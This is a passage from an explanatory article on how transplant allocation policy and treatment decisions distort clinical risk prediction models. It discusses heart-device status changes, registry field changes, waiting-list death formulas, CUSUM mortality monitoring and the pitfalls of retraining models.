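In transplantation, national policy also affects who dies. The United States ranks adults waiting for a heart by status, from 1 (most urgent) to 6, under rules last overhauled in 2018. Status depends partly on what device, if any, supports the patient's heart. Temporary devices such as the balloon pump, which inflates in the aorta with each heartbeat, can qualify a patient for status 2.

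Doctors quickly adapted their use of devices that support patients awaiting a heart transplant. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Colvin, Smith and colleagues, shows that the share of heart transplants going to patients supported only by a balloon pump or only by ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, rose from 8.8% in 2017 to 33.1% in 2019. The report attributes the growth in temporary devices to efforts to improve patients' access to transplants. Transplants in patients supported only by an LVAD, usually a long-term implanted pump, fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024.

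A model trained on data from before 2018 would have learned that a balloon pump indicates a very sick patient. From 2018, some patients had one partly because it moved them up the list, so the model would probably overestimate their risk. The transplant network saw a similar problem in its own categories, where more and more status 2 candidates had about the same risk of death as status 3 candidates. It revised the criteria for these devices in September 2025, which may again change what they indicate about a patient's risk. The heart waiting-list models compared by Luo, Skandari and colleagues used data only up to 2023, before the 2025 revision.

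The registry's data fields also changed. It first reported the Impella, a small pump inside the heart, as a separate device in 2021, but until 2023 it counted one version, the Impella 5.5, as an LVAD or "other". A model that uses "LVAD" as an input may therefore treat patients with the same device differently depending on the year.

Policy also determines how many candidates die waiting, even if they are equally ill. If the rates of death and transplantation are constant and nobody leaves the list for other reasons:

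share who die waiting = death rate / (death rate + transplant rate)

In 2024, status 1 heart-transplant candidates had 99.7 deaths and 1,932 transplants per 100 patient-years, so about 5% would die waiting. At half that transplant rate, about 9% would die waiting. With no transplants, 63% would die within a year. The predictions of a model trained on waiting-list deaths therefore reflect the supply of hearts as well as the severity of illness.

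Censoring candidates at transplant, as the heart waiting-list models did, doesn't solve this problem, because the sickest tend to leave the list first. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* corrects for this by weighting candidates on the liver waiting list of Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. If three-quarters of candidates like a given patient have already left the list, each one who remains counts as four. The weighting and updated blood tests together raised the concordance index by only 0.004 over the original MELD score. The weights depend on the allocation rules, so analysts must re-estimate them when the rules change.

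### Monitoring and updating

Hospitals need to monitor deaths and treatment decisions as well as accuracy. In the example of 200 patients, the original model predicts 60 deaths. Withholding treatment leads to 90 deaths, 1.5 times the predicted number, while better care leads to 30, half the predicted number. Unlike the AUROC, this comparison correctly shows whether outcomes got worse or better, although other changes in the hospital could also affect it.

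A CUSUM chart makes the same comparison patient by patient. Börner, Schoenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-Adjusted Monitoring of In-Hospital Mortality after Liver Transplantation*, developed one using data from 1,066 patients. In a common version, designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the score after each patient is:

C_new = max(0, C_old + w)

w = ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a death, and −ln(1 + p) after a survival

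Here p is the patient's predicted risk. A death adds 0.60 to the total if p was 10%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. Staff investigate when the total passes a set limit.

The predicted risks have to come from a fixed version of the model. If the hospital retrains the model after withholding treatment from flagged patients, the new version will give those patients an 80% risk. It will then predict ninety deaths, so the chart will show nothing unusual when they occur. If the hospital instead retrains the model after improving care, flagged patients will appear to have a 20% risk. Staff may then stop giving them extra care, and deaths could return to their old level.

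A model that nobody updates becomes outdated. In an article by Rea for the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, Rahul Krishnan, who co-leads the DynaMELD project, says that MELD has become less well calibrated as the patient population has changed. *MELD 3.i* (2025) proposes a way to adjust the score's existing formula as patients and practices change. Developers can test such updates on old data by repeating temporal validation one period after another. *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation* (de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sequential testing to approximate prospective use. Such tests can't show how doctors will respond to a model's predictions.

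van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest models that estimate a patient's risk under each possible treatment. For a flagged patient, such a model might give an 80% risk without treatment, 50% with standard care and 20% with better care. The estimates could remain correct when the hospital changes its policy, because they don't assume that past treatment will continue. But learning them requires data from randomised trials, or records detailed enough to explain why doctors treated some patients and not others.
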